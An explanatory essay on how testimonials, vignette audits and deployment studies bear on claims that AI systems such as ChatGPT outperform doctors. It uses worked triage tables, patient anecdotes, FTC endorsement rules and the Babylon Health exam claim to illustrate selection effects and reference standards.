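# Anecdotes, Audits and Outcomes as Evidence That AI Beats Doctors

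## What is being claimed, and the three kinds of evidence

Large language models are AI systems that learn from very large amounts of text and answer questions in ordinary prose. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, made them familiar to the public, and people soon began asking it about symptoms, test results and medicines. Chen, Alyakin and colleagues (2026) found 4,609 peer-reviewed studies of such models in clinical medicine between January 2022 and September 2025, roughly three a day. Politicians, investors and some doctors now say that AI is better than doctors. Whether they are right matters most for deciding how much autonomy to give a system, meaning how far its decisions take effect without a person approving them first.

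On 29 September 2026, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, told the Make America Healthy Again summit in Washington that AI can give a patient a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country". Littrell reported his reasoning in *Six physician groups push back on claims that AI is better informed* (2026). He said that a medical record can run to a thousand pages, and that AI can read it but a doctor with six minutes for the visit cannot. Gounder also quotes him in *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions* as saying that the technology could "free us from medical tyranny".

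Six weeks earlier, JAMA, the journal of the American Medical Association, had published *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (2026), an essay by the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla. The four wrote that AI already rivals or outperforms licensed physicians at five cognitive tasks: getting the relevant information from a patient, listing the possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment in line with guidelines, and managing chronic disease. For this kind of work, they expect AI alone to give better care than physicians, whether or not the physicians use AI.

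### What "AI beats doctors" leaves out

"AI beats doctors" is neither true nor false until someone specifies the task, the set of cases, the comparator (what the AI is compared with) and the measure.

Kennedy's point about a thousand pages concerns one task, reading a record. Six physician organisations, including the American Medical Association, replied the next day without naming him. They wrote that physicians evaluate patients in context, ask questions and take responsibility for the care they give. Both sides could be right, since a program might read a long record better than any doctor and still have no part in examining the patient. Emanuel, though confident in AI, also disagreed with Kennedy. Perrone (2026), in *RFK Jr.'s embrace of AI confounds some MAHA allies and medical experts*, quotes him objecting that AI aggregates the medical literature, so what people get from it is medical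 expertise. On that account, AI may well be better informed than a given doctor, but it is a poor way to avoid relying on experts, because it draws on what they wrote.

The case mix, meaning the proportions of easy, hard, mild and severe cases in a test or clinic, matters just as much. Diagnostic puzzles from a medical journal have little in common with the coughs, rashes and sore backs of an ordinary morning in general practice. Emanuel and his co-authors concede that most of their evidence comes from simulated encounters, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026).

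The comparison changes even within a single speech. Kennedy's headline claim compares AI with any doctor in the country, while his supporting argument compares it with a doctor who has six minutes and has not read the file. He also said that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told him it would now be malpractice to diagnose or prescribe without checking AI first. That claim compares doctors who use AI with doctors who do not, and it could be true even if AI alone were worse than either. The JAMA essay compares AI alone with both groups. The doctors' working conditions also matter. In one study that the essay relies on, the physicians worked without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. For someone who cannot get an appointment at all, the right comparison may be with no care.

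Whether AI is "better" than doctors depends on what is measured. The measure could be correct diagnoses, correct advice, the cost of tests or patient recovery, and a system can do better than doctors on one of these and worse on another.

### Stories, tests and clinics

Three kinds of evidence feed the public argument, and different people produce each.

A testimonial is a user's or clinician's story about one case in which an AI system helped or harmed someone. Patients and doctors supply the stories, and journalists, campaigners and companies choose which to pass on. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) includes one from Ayrin Santoso, a tax professional in San Francisco whose mother in Indonesia had suddenly lost vision in one eye. The family blamed fatigue. Santoso typed the symptoms into ChatGPT, and its reply raised the possibility of a stroke or a hypertensive crisis, a dangerous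 surge in blood pressure. Her mother measured her blood pressure, went to hospital and has since regained most of the sight in that eye.

In a vignette audit, outsiders, usually academic researchers, give the system a set of vignettes and score its answers. Each vignette is a short written description of a patient, with a correct answer fixed in advance, and no patient takes part. According to *Generating Population-Linked Case Vignettes From Nationwide Triage Data*, medical professionals have often written vignettes from real cases or teaching materials. The small number of cases limits the range of patients they can represent. Researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, ran a vignette audit of OpenAI's consumer tool ChatGPT Health. They wrote 60 cases across 21 specialties and ran each under 16 conditions, changing details such as the patient's race or whether someone played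 down the symptoms, for a total of 960 interactions.

A deployment study follows a system at work in real care, with or without a comparison group. Clinics, hospitals and health services run these studies, sometimes with the company that makes the tool. They cost more and take longer than audits, and there are few of them. Of the 4,609 studies that Chen and colleagues found, 1,857 used simulated scenarios and 1,704 used exam-style tasks. The remaining 1,048 used real patient data, but only 19 of those were prospective randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets the AI and researchers then follow what happens. The figure of 1,048 probably overstates how much AI has been studied in real care, because a team can run a model over old records without any doctor or patient acting on the answers.

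### A hundred invented patients

Much of the dispute is about triage, which means deciding how urgently a person needs care and where they should get it. In a made-up example, 100 patients describe their symptoms to an AI system and, separately, to a doctor. Each tells every patient either to go to emergency care now or to wait for an ordinary appointment.

| What the patient needs | AI: go now | AI: wait | Doctor: go now | Doctor: wait |
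|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency care (20 patients) | 18 | 2 | 15 | 5 |
| Ordinary care (80 patients) | 24 | 56 | 8 | 72 |

Sensitivity is the share of true emergencies that the adviser catches. The AI catches 18 of 20 (90%), and the doctor catches 15 of 20 (75%). Specificity is the share of the other patients whom the adviser correctly tells to wait. The AI correctly tells 56 of 80 to wait (70%), and the doctor 72 of 80 (90%).

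Under-triage is the error of advising less urgent care than a case needs, and over-triage is the error of advising more. Here the AI under-triages two patients and over-triages 24, while the doctor under-triages five and over-triages eight.

The claim "The AI beats the doctor at triage" is true if the measure is emergencies caught, but false if it is the share of all 100 patients who get correct advice, because the AI is right 74 times and the doctor 87 times. Choosing the AI over the doctor here spares three people a dangerous wait and sends 16 more on a needless trip to the emergency department. Whether that is a good exchange depends on how bad the waits would have been and how crowded the department is, and an accuracy score measures neither.

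The case mix can change which adviser scores higher, even if neither adviser changes. Suppose a test reverses the earlier proportions, with 80 emergencies and 20 ordinary cases, while sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The AI now gives correct advice to 86 patients (72 emergencies and 14 others) and the doctor to 78 (60 and 18). On overall score alone, the AI beats the doctor on this test but loses on the earlier one. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Pediatric Lung Sound Analysis*, a review of AI that analyses recordings of children's breathing, says that a single figure varies with the proportion of people who have the condition, so a fair evaluation needs the whole table. The review also found that many studies gave too few numbers to fill one in.

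The left-hand column of the table also relies on the unstated assumption that somebody knows what each patient needed. The answer that scorers treat as correct is called the reference standard. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes how three physicians set the correct level of urgency for each case in the ChatGPT Health audit, using guidelines from 56 medical societies. The procedure was careful, but the physicians were judging cases on paper, so their answers could not be checked against how an illness later developed.

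A faulty standard can reverse the result of a comparison. Suppose four of the 20 "emergencies" could safely have waited, and the doctor told all four to wait while the AI sent all four to hospital. With the labels corrected, the doctor has caught 15 of 16 true emergencies (94%) and the AI has caught 14 (88%). The AI's lead in sensitivity came entirely from the mislabelled cases. There is a real and more extreme example in dentistry. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, a review of AI that looks for inflammation around the roots of teeth, cites a label with a sensitivity of 0.27 against histopathology, the examination of tissue under a microscope. That label misses almost three-quarters of the disease, and a system that agreed with it perfectly would miss the same cases.

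The table has no column for doctors who see the AI's advice before giving their own. Their results can't be worked out from the other two columns, because they depend on which of the AI's suggestions the doctors accept. A doctor who overrules the good suggestions and follows the bad ones will do worse than either the AI or the doctor would alone.

### What was done and what happened

Every number in the table describes the advice given to the 100 patients, before any of them has recovered, worsened or died. Some of the 18 whom the AI correctly told to go to hospital might still stay at home.

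Health services have long separated process measures from outcome measures. *Types of Health Care Quality Measures*, a guide from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), follows the physician Avedis Donabedian's scheme. Process measures show what a provider does for patients, such as the percentage who receive a mammogram or an immunisation. Outcome measures show the effect on patients' health, such as the percentage who die as a result of surgery. In studies of AI, the appropriateness of the recorded diagnosis is a process measure, and treatment failure is an outcome measure.

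Process measures are quicker to collect, and they make up most of the quality measures that American health care reports to the public. They are useful when other research has already tied the process to better health, but can mislead when it has not. Sumant Ranji, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, makes this objection to the JAMA essay in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*. He argues that decades of experience in medicine have shown that a better score on a measurable process need not mean better care, and that many of the studies that favour AI measure only discrete steps such as gathering information or choosing tests. His example is a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics, where an AI tool improved the written diagnoses and treatment plans but made no difference to treatment failure.

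Outcomes can also mislead. AHRQ cautions that an outcome has many causes, many of them beyond the provider's control, and that the statistical methods for adjusting for how ill patients were initially are still developing. A hospital that sees fewer deaths after adopting an AI tool may have admitted healthier people that year. Randomised trials reduce this problem because assigning the AI by chance tends to spread the sicker patients evenly across both groups, so the 19 trials are stronger evidence than one might expect from so few.

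### The missing total

The same 100 patients show why true stories can mislead. The doctor told five people with emergencies to wait, and the AI made that mistake with only two, so at least three people can truthfully tell a powerful story about the AI catching an emergency that the doctor missed. The 24 people whom the AI sent to hospital unnecessarily have less dramatic stories and less reason to tell them. A program that sent everybody to hospital, whatever their symptoms, would produce five of the powerful stories but be useless for triage. To tell the two programs apart, a listener needs to know the denominator, which is the total number of cases the stories were drawn from, and what happened in the rest of those cases.

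That is a selection effect, a distortion that occurs when the cases, people or results we see are not a fair sample of all of them. It can make AI look worse than it is as easily as better. If only the two people whom the AI wrongly told to wait spoke up, the system would look lethal.

The denominator is enormous. In January 2026 OpenAI reported that more than 40 million people worldwide asked ChatGPT healthcare questions each day, and that one in four of its more than 800 million regular users did so each week. Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026) says the figures come from anonymised interactions and a survey of users. The count covers ChatGPT as a whole, although Mount Sinai's announcement attaches it to ChatGPT Health, and it includes questions about insurance and billing as well as symptoms. It doesn't measure how many people got a correct answer or came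 to harm, but it gives a sense of how many stories to expect. If one in every 100,000 of those daily users had a rescue worth telling, 400 new testimonials would appear every day, and an equal rate of disasters would add 400 more.

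## User testimonials: how they arise and what they can prove

Those 800 stories a day would appear only if everyone who had one told it. Most people don't, and few of the stories that are told reach anyone beyond friends and family. The ones that reach a national audience are an unrepresentative sample, but some are detailed enough to check.

### Two rescues and a poisoning

Bethany Crystal, who runs a consulting business in New York, woke from a nap to find red spots all over her legs. She asked ChatGPT about them and recalls it replying, "You need immediate evaluation for possible bleeding risk". Over three frightening days she learned that she had immune thrombocytopenic purpura, a rare disorder in which the immune system destroys platelets, the cell fragments that help blood clot. She says she might not have reached the emergency room in time if ChatGPT had been less insistent.

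Michigan Public's *ChatGPT saved my life*, a National Public Radio report from January 2026, takes her story from a video she made herself. The report cites no doctor who treated her and no record of her exchange with ChatGPT, so even the diagnosis rests on her word. There is no particular reason to doubt her, since red spots are a well-known sign of low platelets. ChatGPT's contribution is harder to judge, because someone with spots all over her legs might have called a doctor that day anyway.

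In September 2023, TODAY's *A boy saw 17 doctors over 3 years for chronic pain* told a second story, about a boy called Alex whose pain began when he was four. A dentist suspected that he was grinding his teeth, an orthodontist fitted a palate expander, a neurologist diagnosed migraine, and a physical therapist raised the possibility of a malformation where the skull meets the spine. His mother, Courtney, finally typed the notes from his MRI scans into ChatGPT line by line and added that he would not sit cross-legged. ChatGPT suggested tethered cord syndrome, in which tissue attachments stretch the spinal cord and stop it from moving freely. Courtney joined a Facebook group for families of children with the condition, recognised Alex in their stories, and took the idea to a new neurosurgeon. By her account, the surgeon saw the problem on the MRI images at once.

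That surgeon, Holly Gilmer, spoke to TODAY on the record about the condition and the operation to free the cord, so both are well attested. The 17 doctors and the ChatGPT exchange rest on Courtney's account. The article does not give the number of other diagnoses ChatGPT offered her, and a single confident answer would be more impressive than a list of twenty that included the right one. The abnormality was also visible to a specialist who knew what to look for, so the decisive step may have been getting the scans to her. If Courtney remembers the sequence correctly, though, ChatGPT's suggestion led her to that specialist.

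The strongest medical evidence is for a case of harm. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history who came to an emergency department worried that his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day he was hallucinating and had tried to escape, and the doctors held him involuntarily. His chloride reading was high, but the electrical charges in his blood did not balance as they should have. Bromide can register as chloride on the standard test. A dedicated test showed 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre of blood, more than 200 times the upper end of the normal range.

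As he recovered, the man explained that he had read about the ill effects of table salt (sodium chloride) and had decided to remove chloride from his diet as a personal experiment. For three months he had replaced table salt with sodium bromide, which he bought online after consulting ChatGPT. He spent three weeks in hospital and was stable without medication two weeks after discharge.

The laboratory result leaves little doubt about the poisoning, but ChatGPT's part in it is less certain. The doctors never saw the conversation and wrote that they could never know exactly what it contained. According to their report, the man had read in it that bromide can replace chloride, "though likely for other purposes, such as cleaning". When the doctors asked ChatGPT 3.5, one of the two versions he might have used, what chloride can be replaced with, the answer included bromide. ChatGPT noted that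 context matters, but it gave no specific health warning and did not ask why they wanted to know. Their question, as they report it, did not mention food, and bromide is a chemically reasonable answer to it.

For Alex and the poisoned man, the illness is much better documented than the conversation with the chatbot, because hospitals keep records of illness, while a chat stays in the user's account unless the user shares it.

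### From a single use to a headline

For a success story to reach the public, someone has to ask the system about a health problem, the system has to be right about something important, the user has to find out that it was right and tell people, and others have to repeat the story. Cases drop out at every stage, and failures and successes drop out at different rates.

Much of the bias in testimonials arises because users are more likely to discover that ChatGPT's warning was right than that its reassurance was wrong. When ChatGPT tells someone to go to hospital and doctors there find a dangerous illness, the user learns within hours or days that the advice was right. When it wrongly tells someone not to worry, that person may recover anyway and never learn of the mistake. Others may die, or get the correct diagnosis months later and not connect it with a half-forgotten chat.

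*ChatGPT sent me to the ER* is a success story that includes an earlier miss. Orenstein recalls waking with pain in the left side of his head, including his neck, his jaw and behind his eye. ChatGPT first said he probably had jaw trouble from grinding his teeth, which was also his own guess, so he took ibuprofen and carried on. When the pain got worse, he later consulted ChatGPT again, and it told him to drop everything and go to the emergency room, which he says was right. If he had died after the first answer, the case would have been a missed diagnosis, and there might have been no testimonial to report it.

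When a user dies, relatives can still tell the story if they find the conversation on a phone. Michigan Public reports that OpenAI faces several lawsuits alleging psychological harm, including claims related to suicide. However, a family can more easily recognise a long, disturbing exchange as a cause of death than one reassuring answer about chest pain.

Users also choose which experiences to share. Freethink's *Second opinions in the age of ChatGPT* opens with a viral Reddit post by a man whose wife developed a fever after a surgeon removed a cyst. Her doctor had said the cyst was not infected, and she wanted to wait. ChatGPT urged them to go to the emergency room, where she turned out to have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Freethink calls the story unverified and adds that people who get wrong answers probably post less often than people who benefit. That is plausible,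 because a bad outcome after following a chatbot's advice can be embarrassing, but Freethink gives no figures for the difference.

Doctors' stories are selected differently from users' stories. A hospital doctor meets people for whom a chatbot's advice went wrong or who needed treatment anyway, but seldom hears from those it correctly told to stay at home. Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, told National Public Radio about a patient with testicular cancer whom an AI system had advised to try ivermectin, an antiparasitic drug.

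The testimonials that survive are then retold, so several articles may describe a single case. People magazine ran Alex's story the day after TODAY did, and Epocrates, a reference service for clinicians, included both articles among the sources for its own version, *Young boy suffering chronic pain for 3 years*.

Companies repeat stories too. Lauren Bannon told reporters that she would have taken medication for rheumatoid arthritis if she had not consulted ChatGPT. According to Fox News, an ultrasound then found two small lumps in her thyroid, which proved to be cancer. OpenAI now publishes her story on its site, including her statement that "Without it, the cancer would have spread". Her diagnosis doesn't show that the cancer would have spread, and many thyroid cancers grow slowly. Another story on OpenAI's site quotes a man named Ben, who calls ChatGPT "one of the things that has saved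 Jack's life" and uses it to keep track of the boy's care. Both stories appear beside links to more success stories.

Reports of harm are also distorted once they become news. Psychiatric Times' *Bromine and Bromism* (2025) accuses the New York Post of sensationalising the bromide report with a headline about "dangerous ChatGPT advice". Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* says the chatbot suggested that the man swap his table salt for sodium bromide, but omits the remark about cleaning and the fact that the chat log was missing. It also changes the doctors' follow-up question to one about removing chloride from the diet, which makes the answer look much worse.

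The table uses invented rates to show how much these filters can distort the evidence. Only the 40 million is based on a real figure, OpenAI's count of the people who ask ChatGPT about health care each day, treated here as one use each.

| Per day, at invented rates | Correct catches | Harms |
|---|---|---|
| Uses | 40 million | 40 million |
| How often it happens | 1 in 100,000 uses | 1 in 10,000 uses |
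| Cases | 400 | 4,000 |
| How often someone tells the story publicly | 1 in 100 cases | 1 in 10,000 cases |
| Public stories | 4 | 0.4 |

The public hears four success stories a day and one harm story every two and a half days. Successes outnumber harms ten to one in the stories, although harms are ten times as common in reality. In general,

success stories ÷ harm stories = (catches ÷ harms) × (telling rate for catches ÷ telling rate for harms).

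Here that is 1/10 × 100 = 10. If people told one harm in 1,000, harm stories would be as common as success stories, and if they told one in 100, there would be 40 harm stories a day against the same four success stories. Nobody can work out the number of harms and successes from the stories without knowing what share of each people tell. The example is no evidence that ChatGPT does more harm than good, since different invented rates would give the opposite answer.

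### What a flood of success stories is worth

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence favours one explanation over another. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if the first explanation is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the second is true. Multiplying the earlier odds on the first explanation by this ratio gives the new odds, so a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

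Suppose, again with invented rates, that a system is either good or bad. The good one makes a correct catch in 1 of 100,000 uses and does harm equally often. The bad one makes half as many catches and does ten times as much harm. With the same 40 million uses and telling rates as before, the good system produces four success stories on an average day and the bad one produces two. If stories arise independently, the chance of at least one on a given day is 98% for the good system and 86% for the bad. Seeing at least one story that day therefore favors the good system by a likelihood ratio of only 98/86, or about 1.14. Someone who started out thinking the two equally likely should raise the chance that the system is good from 50% to 53%.

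After a week, at least one success story is almost certain whichever system people are using, so the ratio falls to 1.00. Reports from people who say the system saved them are then no evidence for one system over the other, even if they are all telling the truth.

Counting the stories would help if we knew how often users tell them. In a week, the good system should produce about 28 stories and the bad one about 14. But the bad system can also produce 28 if its users are twice as likely to tell their stories, or if its maker seeks out grateful users.

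Harm stories can be more informative, because a good system produces fewer of them. In this example, the chance of at least one harm story in ten days is 33% for the good system and 98% for the bad one. That is a likelihood ratio of about one-third, so learning that there was such a story lowers the probability that the system is good from 50% to about 25%. Over a year, however, even the good system would produce about 15 harm stories, so learning that ChatGPT has hurt somebody would do no more to distinguish the systems than learning that it has saved somebody.

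### When one case is enough

A single case can still refute a claim that something never happens. Alex's case is evidence against the claim that a chatbot could not name a condition that several specialists had missed, and with the chat log it would be enough to refute that claim.

Single cases also reveal dangers that nobody thought to test for. A researcher writing test cases about urgent symptoms would probably not have included a healthy man looking for a salt substitute. Drug safety has long depended on such reports. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* reviewed products withdrawn between 1953 and 2013 and found that case reports were part of the evidence for 71% of withdrawals. They were the main source for 85% of withdrawals in the 1950s, 64% in the 1990s and 35% since 2000, although the last figure is based on few products. The review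 covers only withdrawn products, so it cannot show how many alarming reports led to no withdrawal.

A few cases prove cause and effect without further study. Aronson and Hauben (2006), in *Anecdotes that provide definitive evidence*, describe four kinds of drug reaction for which a single well-documented report can be enough:

- The drug itself turns up in the damage, as when a kidney stone consists mostly of triamterene, a diuretic.
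- The site or pattern of the injury points to the drug, as with mouth ulcers from aspirin applied inside the mouth.
- A physical or chemical test demonstrates the reaction. Doctors can, for example, put the drug on a patch of skin and expose it to ultraviolet light, with untreated and unlit patches for comparison.
- The patient has an infection, and the organism matches one in the product.

Aronson and Hauben warn that a drug can be present without having caused the harm. For example, a stone containing only a little triamterene may have formed for other reasons. They also point out that even a definitive case doesn't show how large the risk is, so other studies have to measure it.

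By their standard, the bromide level nearly proves what made the man ill, but it doesn't show what led him to take bromide. For that, the counterpart of the stone's chemistry would be the saved conversation, which would show exactly what ChatGPT wrote to him. Aronson and Hauben also discuss rechallenge, giving a patient the drug again to see whether the reaction returns. The doctors' question to ChatGPT 3.5 was a rough version of this, and a weak one, because they did not know the man's wording or the earlier messages.

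Can one case prove a benefit? Glasziou, Chalmers and colleagues (2007), in *When are randomised trials unnecessary?*, begin with a child who had a plastic bead stuck high in one nostril. A nurse suggested the "mother's kiss", in which someone blocks the clear nostril while the mother blows into the child's mouth. The bead came out easily. Glasziou and colleagues compare the rate of removal during the treatment with the rate before it. They take the treatment as lasting ten seconds and the wait beforehand as two hours, or 720 periods of ten seconds. Nothing happened in those two hours, but they count half a removal, to avoid dividing by zero:

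rate ratio = (1 ÷ 1) ÷ (0.5 ÷ 720) = 1,440.

They suggest that a ratio above 10 very probably reflects a real effect, as long as the probability of such a difference arising by chance is below 1 in 100. They consider ratios of around 2 unsafe to rely on, and cite hormone replacement therapy and beta carotene, where non-randomised evidence of effects that size badly misled medicine. People tend to report successes and not failures, so even for the bead they looked for a series of cases instead of relying on one child. They found a series in which the technique worked for 15 of 19 children.

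This reasoning works only for a condition whose course is predictable without treatment, such as a bead that has not moved for two hours. Glasziou and colleagues list migraine among the episodic conditions, which come and go by themselves. Burt Rosen, a cancer patient in the National Public Radio report, told an AI system that he was having migraines and nausea after sleeping. It asked about his sleeping position and suggested two pillows instead of one, and the headaches disappeared. The second pillow may well have helped, but the headaches could also have stopped by themselves, and his story alone is not enough to tell which happened.

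Alex's case fits the method better because he had gone three years without a diagnosis that explained his symptoms. If the chat named the right condition within a day of his mother first typing in the notes, the same formula gives a ratio of about 2,200. If her account is accurate, that is good evidence that the chat made a difference for Alex, but it doesn't show how often a chat would help other undiagnosed children. A figure comparable to the 15 in 19 would require a record of every parent who typed in a child's scan notes, including those who spent months pursuing a wrong answer.

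### Why readers believe stories anyway

How persuasive a story is depends heavily on the subject. *When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts* (Freling, Yang and colleagues, 2020) combined the results of 61 papers that compared how well anecdotes and statistics persuade readers. Anecdotes had more influence when readers had a high emotional stake, for instance when the threat was severe, the issue concerned health, or the decision affected the readers themselves. Statistics had more influence when the emotional stake was low.

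A testimonial about an AI system that caught a deadly illness usually meets all three conditions that favour anecdotes. How people weigh the evidence may also depend on whom they are deciding for. Booth (2020), in *UTA study*, quotes Ritesh Saini, one of the researchers, as saying that people decide more on facts for others, "but become surprisingly irrational when choosing for self". If so, an official might rightly ask for trial results before approving a system for the public, but trust it for their own care because of a friend's experience.

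Memory may strengthen the effect. Stories come to mind more easily than statistics do, according to a column published by RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute. Someone who has read both an error rate and Crystal's account may later remember the red spots but not the error rate.

This research means that a story's popularity is a poor guide to its strength as evidence. None of it shows that the stories are false or that the people they persuade reach the wrong conclusion.

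### Testimonials in US advertising law

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, states in its *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023) that "consumer endorsements themselves are not competent and reliable scientific evidence." A company that advertises with a customer's story needs the same proof as if it had made the claim itself.

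The guides also treat a testimonial as a claim about typical results. In one of their examples, a heat pump company quotes three customers whose monthly bills fell by $100, $125 and $150, when fewer than 20% of buyers save as much as $100. The advertisement is deceptive even though the customers are telling the truth. Adding "Results not typical" does not fix this, because the FTC tested that wording in other advertisements and found that people still took the results as representative. The company should instead state what buyers can generally expect, such as an average saving of $35 a month.

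The guides also give examples of subtler selection effects. In one, a diet company truthfully advertises that people who stay on its programme for six months typically lose 35 pounds, but only a fifth of those who start stay that long, so the figure misleads anyone thinking of joining. In another, a company asks its customers for feedback and then invites only the happiest to post public reviews. The FTC says this may be deceptive if it makes the posted reviews substantially more positive.

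The FTC's endorsement guides do not cover a customer who praises a product on social media and has no connection to its maker. If the maker features that review on its homepage, the review becomes an endorsement. By the same reasoning, the guides do not cover Bannon's remarks to reporters, but the version on OpenAI's site looks more like an endorsement. The guides are the FTC's interpretation of the law and are not binding by themselves. They also concern advertising, so a minister or a journalist can repeat a story without showing that it is typical.

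The FTC has applied the requirement for proof to DoNotPay, which sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer", an online service that produced demand letters and court documents. The FTC's *Complaint* alleges that the company never tested whether the service performed like a human lawyer, and hired no lawyers to check the quality of its legal features. DoNotPay's website displayed a glowing quotation attributed to the Los Angeles Times. According to the complaint, the quotation came from a high-school student's opinion piece in a section of the newspaper's website where young people post their own writing.

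DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the allegations. In January 2025 the FTC voted 5–0 to approve a final order requiring the company to pay $193,000 and notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. The FTC's *Decision and Order* bars DoNotPay from claiming that a service performs like a professional unless the company has competent and reliable evidence, defined as tests, studies or similar work that qualified people have carried out objectively. The company must also keep any results that contradict its claims, which makes selective reporting harder.

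The order binds only DoNotPay, but its list of professional services includes medical ones. If the company launched an AI doctor, testimonials from grateful patients would not entitle it to advertise that the product performed like a physician. The order requires methods that the profession generally accepts as accurate and reliable, though it does not prescribe a particular kind of test.

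## How vignette audits of symptom checkers work

Auditors choose their cases in advance and record every answer. Unlike a collection of anecdotes, an audit therefore has a known total number of cases and gives failures the same weight as successes.

The best-known audits tested symptom checkers, websites or apps that ask about a person's symptoms and then list possible causes, advise how urgently to seek care, or both. Many of these checkers are older than ChatGPT and work from fixed rules or tables of probabilities. Semigran, Linder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluation of symptom checkers for self diagnosis and triage*, tested 23 free checkers on 45 vignettes. Fifteen of the cases needed emergency care, 15 needed a doctor less urgently, and 15 needed only self-care. The checkers listed the right diagnosis first in 34% of 770 tests, and somewhere in their first 20 suggestions in 58%.

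The symptom checkers gave appropriate triage advice in 57% of 532 tests. Someone collecting success stories could have found about 300 in those tests, but the audit also counted the roughly 230 failures. The checkers did best on emergencies (80% right) and worst on self-care cases (33%), where they tended to send people to a doctor unnecessarily. Medical Xpress' *How accurate are symptom checkers?* (2015) described them as often wrong, but roughly equivalent to the telephone triage lines that primary care practices use.

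Auditors have to decide how to score cases that a symptom checker cannot handle. In *Evaluating the Diagnostic Performance of Symptom Checkers*, the app K Health could not start 18 of the 400 vignettes because its search engine did not include the main complaint, and 35 more failed because of an age limit. Dropping such cases limits the score to patients the app accepts, but counting them as errors penalizes the app for declining to advise on a child, which may be the safest response.

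### From a textbook case to a score

An audit's result depends on who writes the cases, who sets the correct answers, who types the cases in, how the auditors score the output, and what they compare it with. Painter, Hayhoe and colleagues (2022), in *Online Symptom Checkers*, argue that such choices can change the results significantly, and they propose 15 requirements for a common standard.

*A Novel Bayesian General Medical Diagnostic Assistant Achieves Superior Accuracy* reprints one of the 45 cases, about a 12-year-old girl with appendicitis. She has sudden, severe abdominal pain, nausea, vomiting, diarrhoea and a temperature of 40°C. Her abdomen is tense and she has no bowel sounds. The cases came from teaching materials for health professionals and a medical website, according to *Importance of Patient History in Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Medical Diagnosis*.

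The writer of a case usually starts from a diagnosis, so the reference standard for the girl is appendicitis and emergency care. Auditors who use real patients' records have to set the standard some other way. *Triage and Diagnostic Accuracy of Online Symptom Checkers* (Riboli-Sasco, 2023) criticises a study of 168 emergency department records for treating emergency care as the correct answer for nearly all the patients because they had gone to the department. People often go there without needing to, and helping them decide whether to go is one of the main purposes of a symptom checker.

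Next, somebody types the girl's symptoms into the app, working from a short version of the case that gives her age, sex, symptoms and temperature but leaves out the examination. The app may ask something the vignette does not answer, such as how long the pain has lasted, so some auditors add likely details beforehand and others tell the typists what to assume.

The scoring rules can make the same output look much better or worse. The symptom checkers that Semigran and colleagues tested scored far higher when the right diagnosis could appear anywhere in the top 20 than when it had to come first. Triage scores also depend on the rules, because some apps attach a different level of urgency to each possible diagnosis. Semigran and colleagues scored the most urgent level. In a later test on the same cases, *Triage Accuracy of Symptom Checker Apps* (2022), Schmieding scored the level attached to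 the first diagnosis listed.

### Doctors and laypeople on the same cases

A score of 34% is hard to interpret without knowing how doctors would do. In 2016 members of the same Harvard team gave the 45 cases to 234 physicians, with at least 20 solving each case. Harvard Medical School's *Doc Versus Machine* reports that the physicians put the right diagnosis first 72% of the time and in their top three 84% of the time, compared with 51% in the top three for the checkers. The physicians' lead was largest on severe and uncommon conditions. The comparison did not test how well either side questions patients, which is a large part of a real consultation.

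For triage, it may be more useful to compare symptom checkers with laypeople, who would otherwise decide alone. In 2020, Schmieding ran the cases on 22 checkers and compared the results with laypeople's answers. Some apps were better than laypeople at recognising emergencies or at recognising when self-care was enough, but none was better at both. Median triage accuracy was 56%, no better than the 59% found in 2015. The apps had also become less cautious. Those that could recommend all three levels of care recognised 79% of emergencies in 2015 but only 57% in 2020.

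*The diagnostic and triage accuracy of digital and online symptom checker tools* (Wallace, Chan and colleagues, 2022) reviewed ten studies covering 48 checkers. The checkers listed the right diagnosis first in 19% to 38% of cases, depending on the study, and their triage accuracy ranged from 49% to 90%. The diagnostic range excludes a study of patients with HIV or hepatitis C that gave no overall average. The best checker in that study listed the right diagnosis first 16% of the time.

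Eight of the ten studies tested the WebMD symptom checker, and its score ranged from 3% on patients with hepatitis C to 53% on general cases written for Australia. The app may have changed between studies, but a range that wide suggests that the choice of cases strongly affects the score. No single one of these figures can be treated as WebMD's overall accuracy.

### Babylon's exam result

At an event streamed from London's Royal College of Physicians in 2018, the British company Babylon Health announced that its AI gave health advice "on-par with practising clinicians", according to Scientific Computing World's *Babylon AI achieves equivalent accuracy with human doctors*. Babylon had tested the AI on sample questions from the exam for trainee general practitioners (GPs). The South China Morning Post reported that the company put the AI's score at 81%, against an average pass mark of 72%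 over five years. The pass mark is the lowest passing score, so exceeding it doesn't show that the AI outscored the average doctor.

Babylon's own paper, *A comparative study of artificial intelligence and human doctors* (Razzaki, Baker and colleagues, 2018), describes a test of 51 cases. The system got a case right if the correct condition was among its top three suggestions. It was right on 13 of 15 cases from one part of the exam (87%) and 27 of 36 from another (75%). The headline figure matches the simple average of those two percentages, but the system was right on 78% of all 51 cases. The full exam also covers skills that Babylon did not test.

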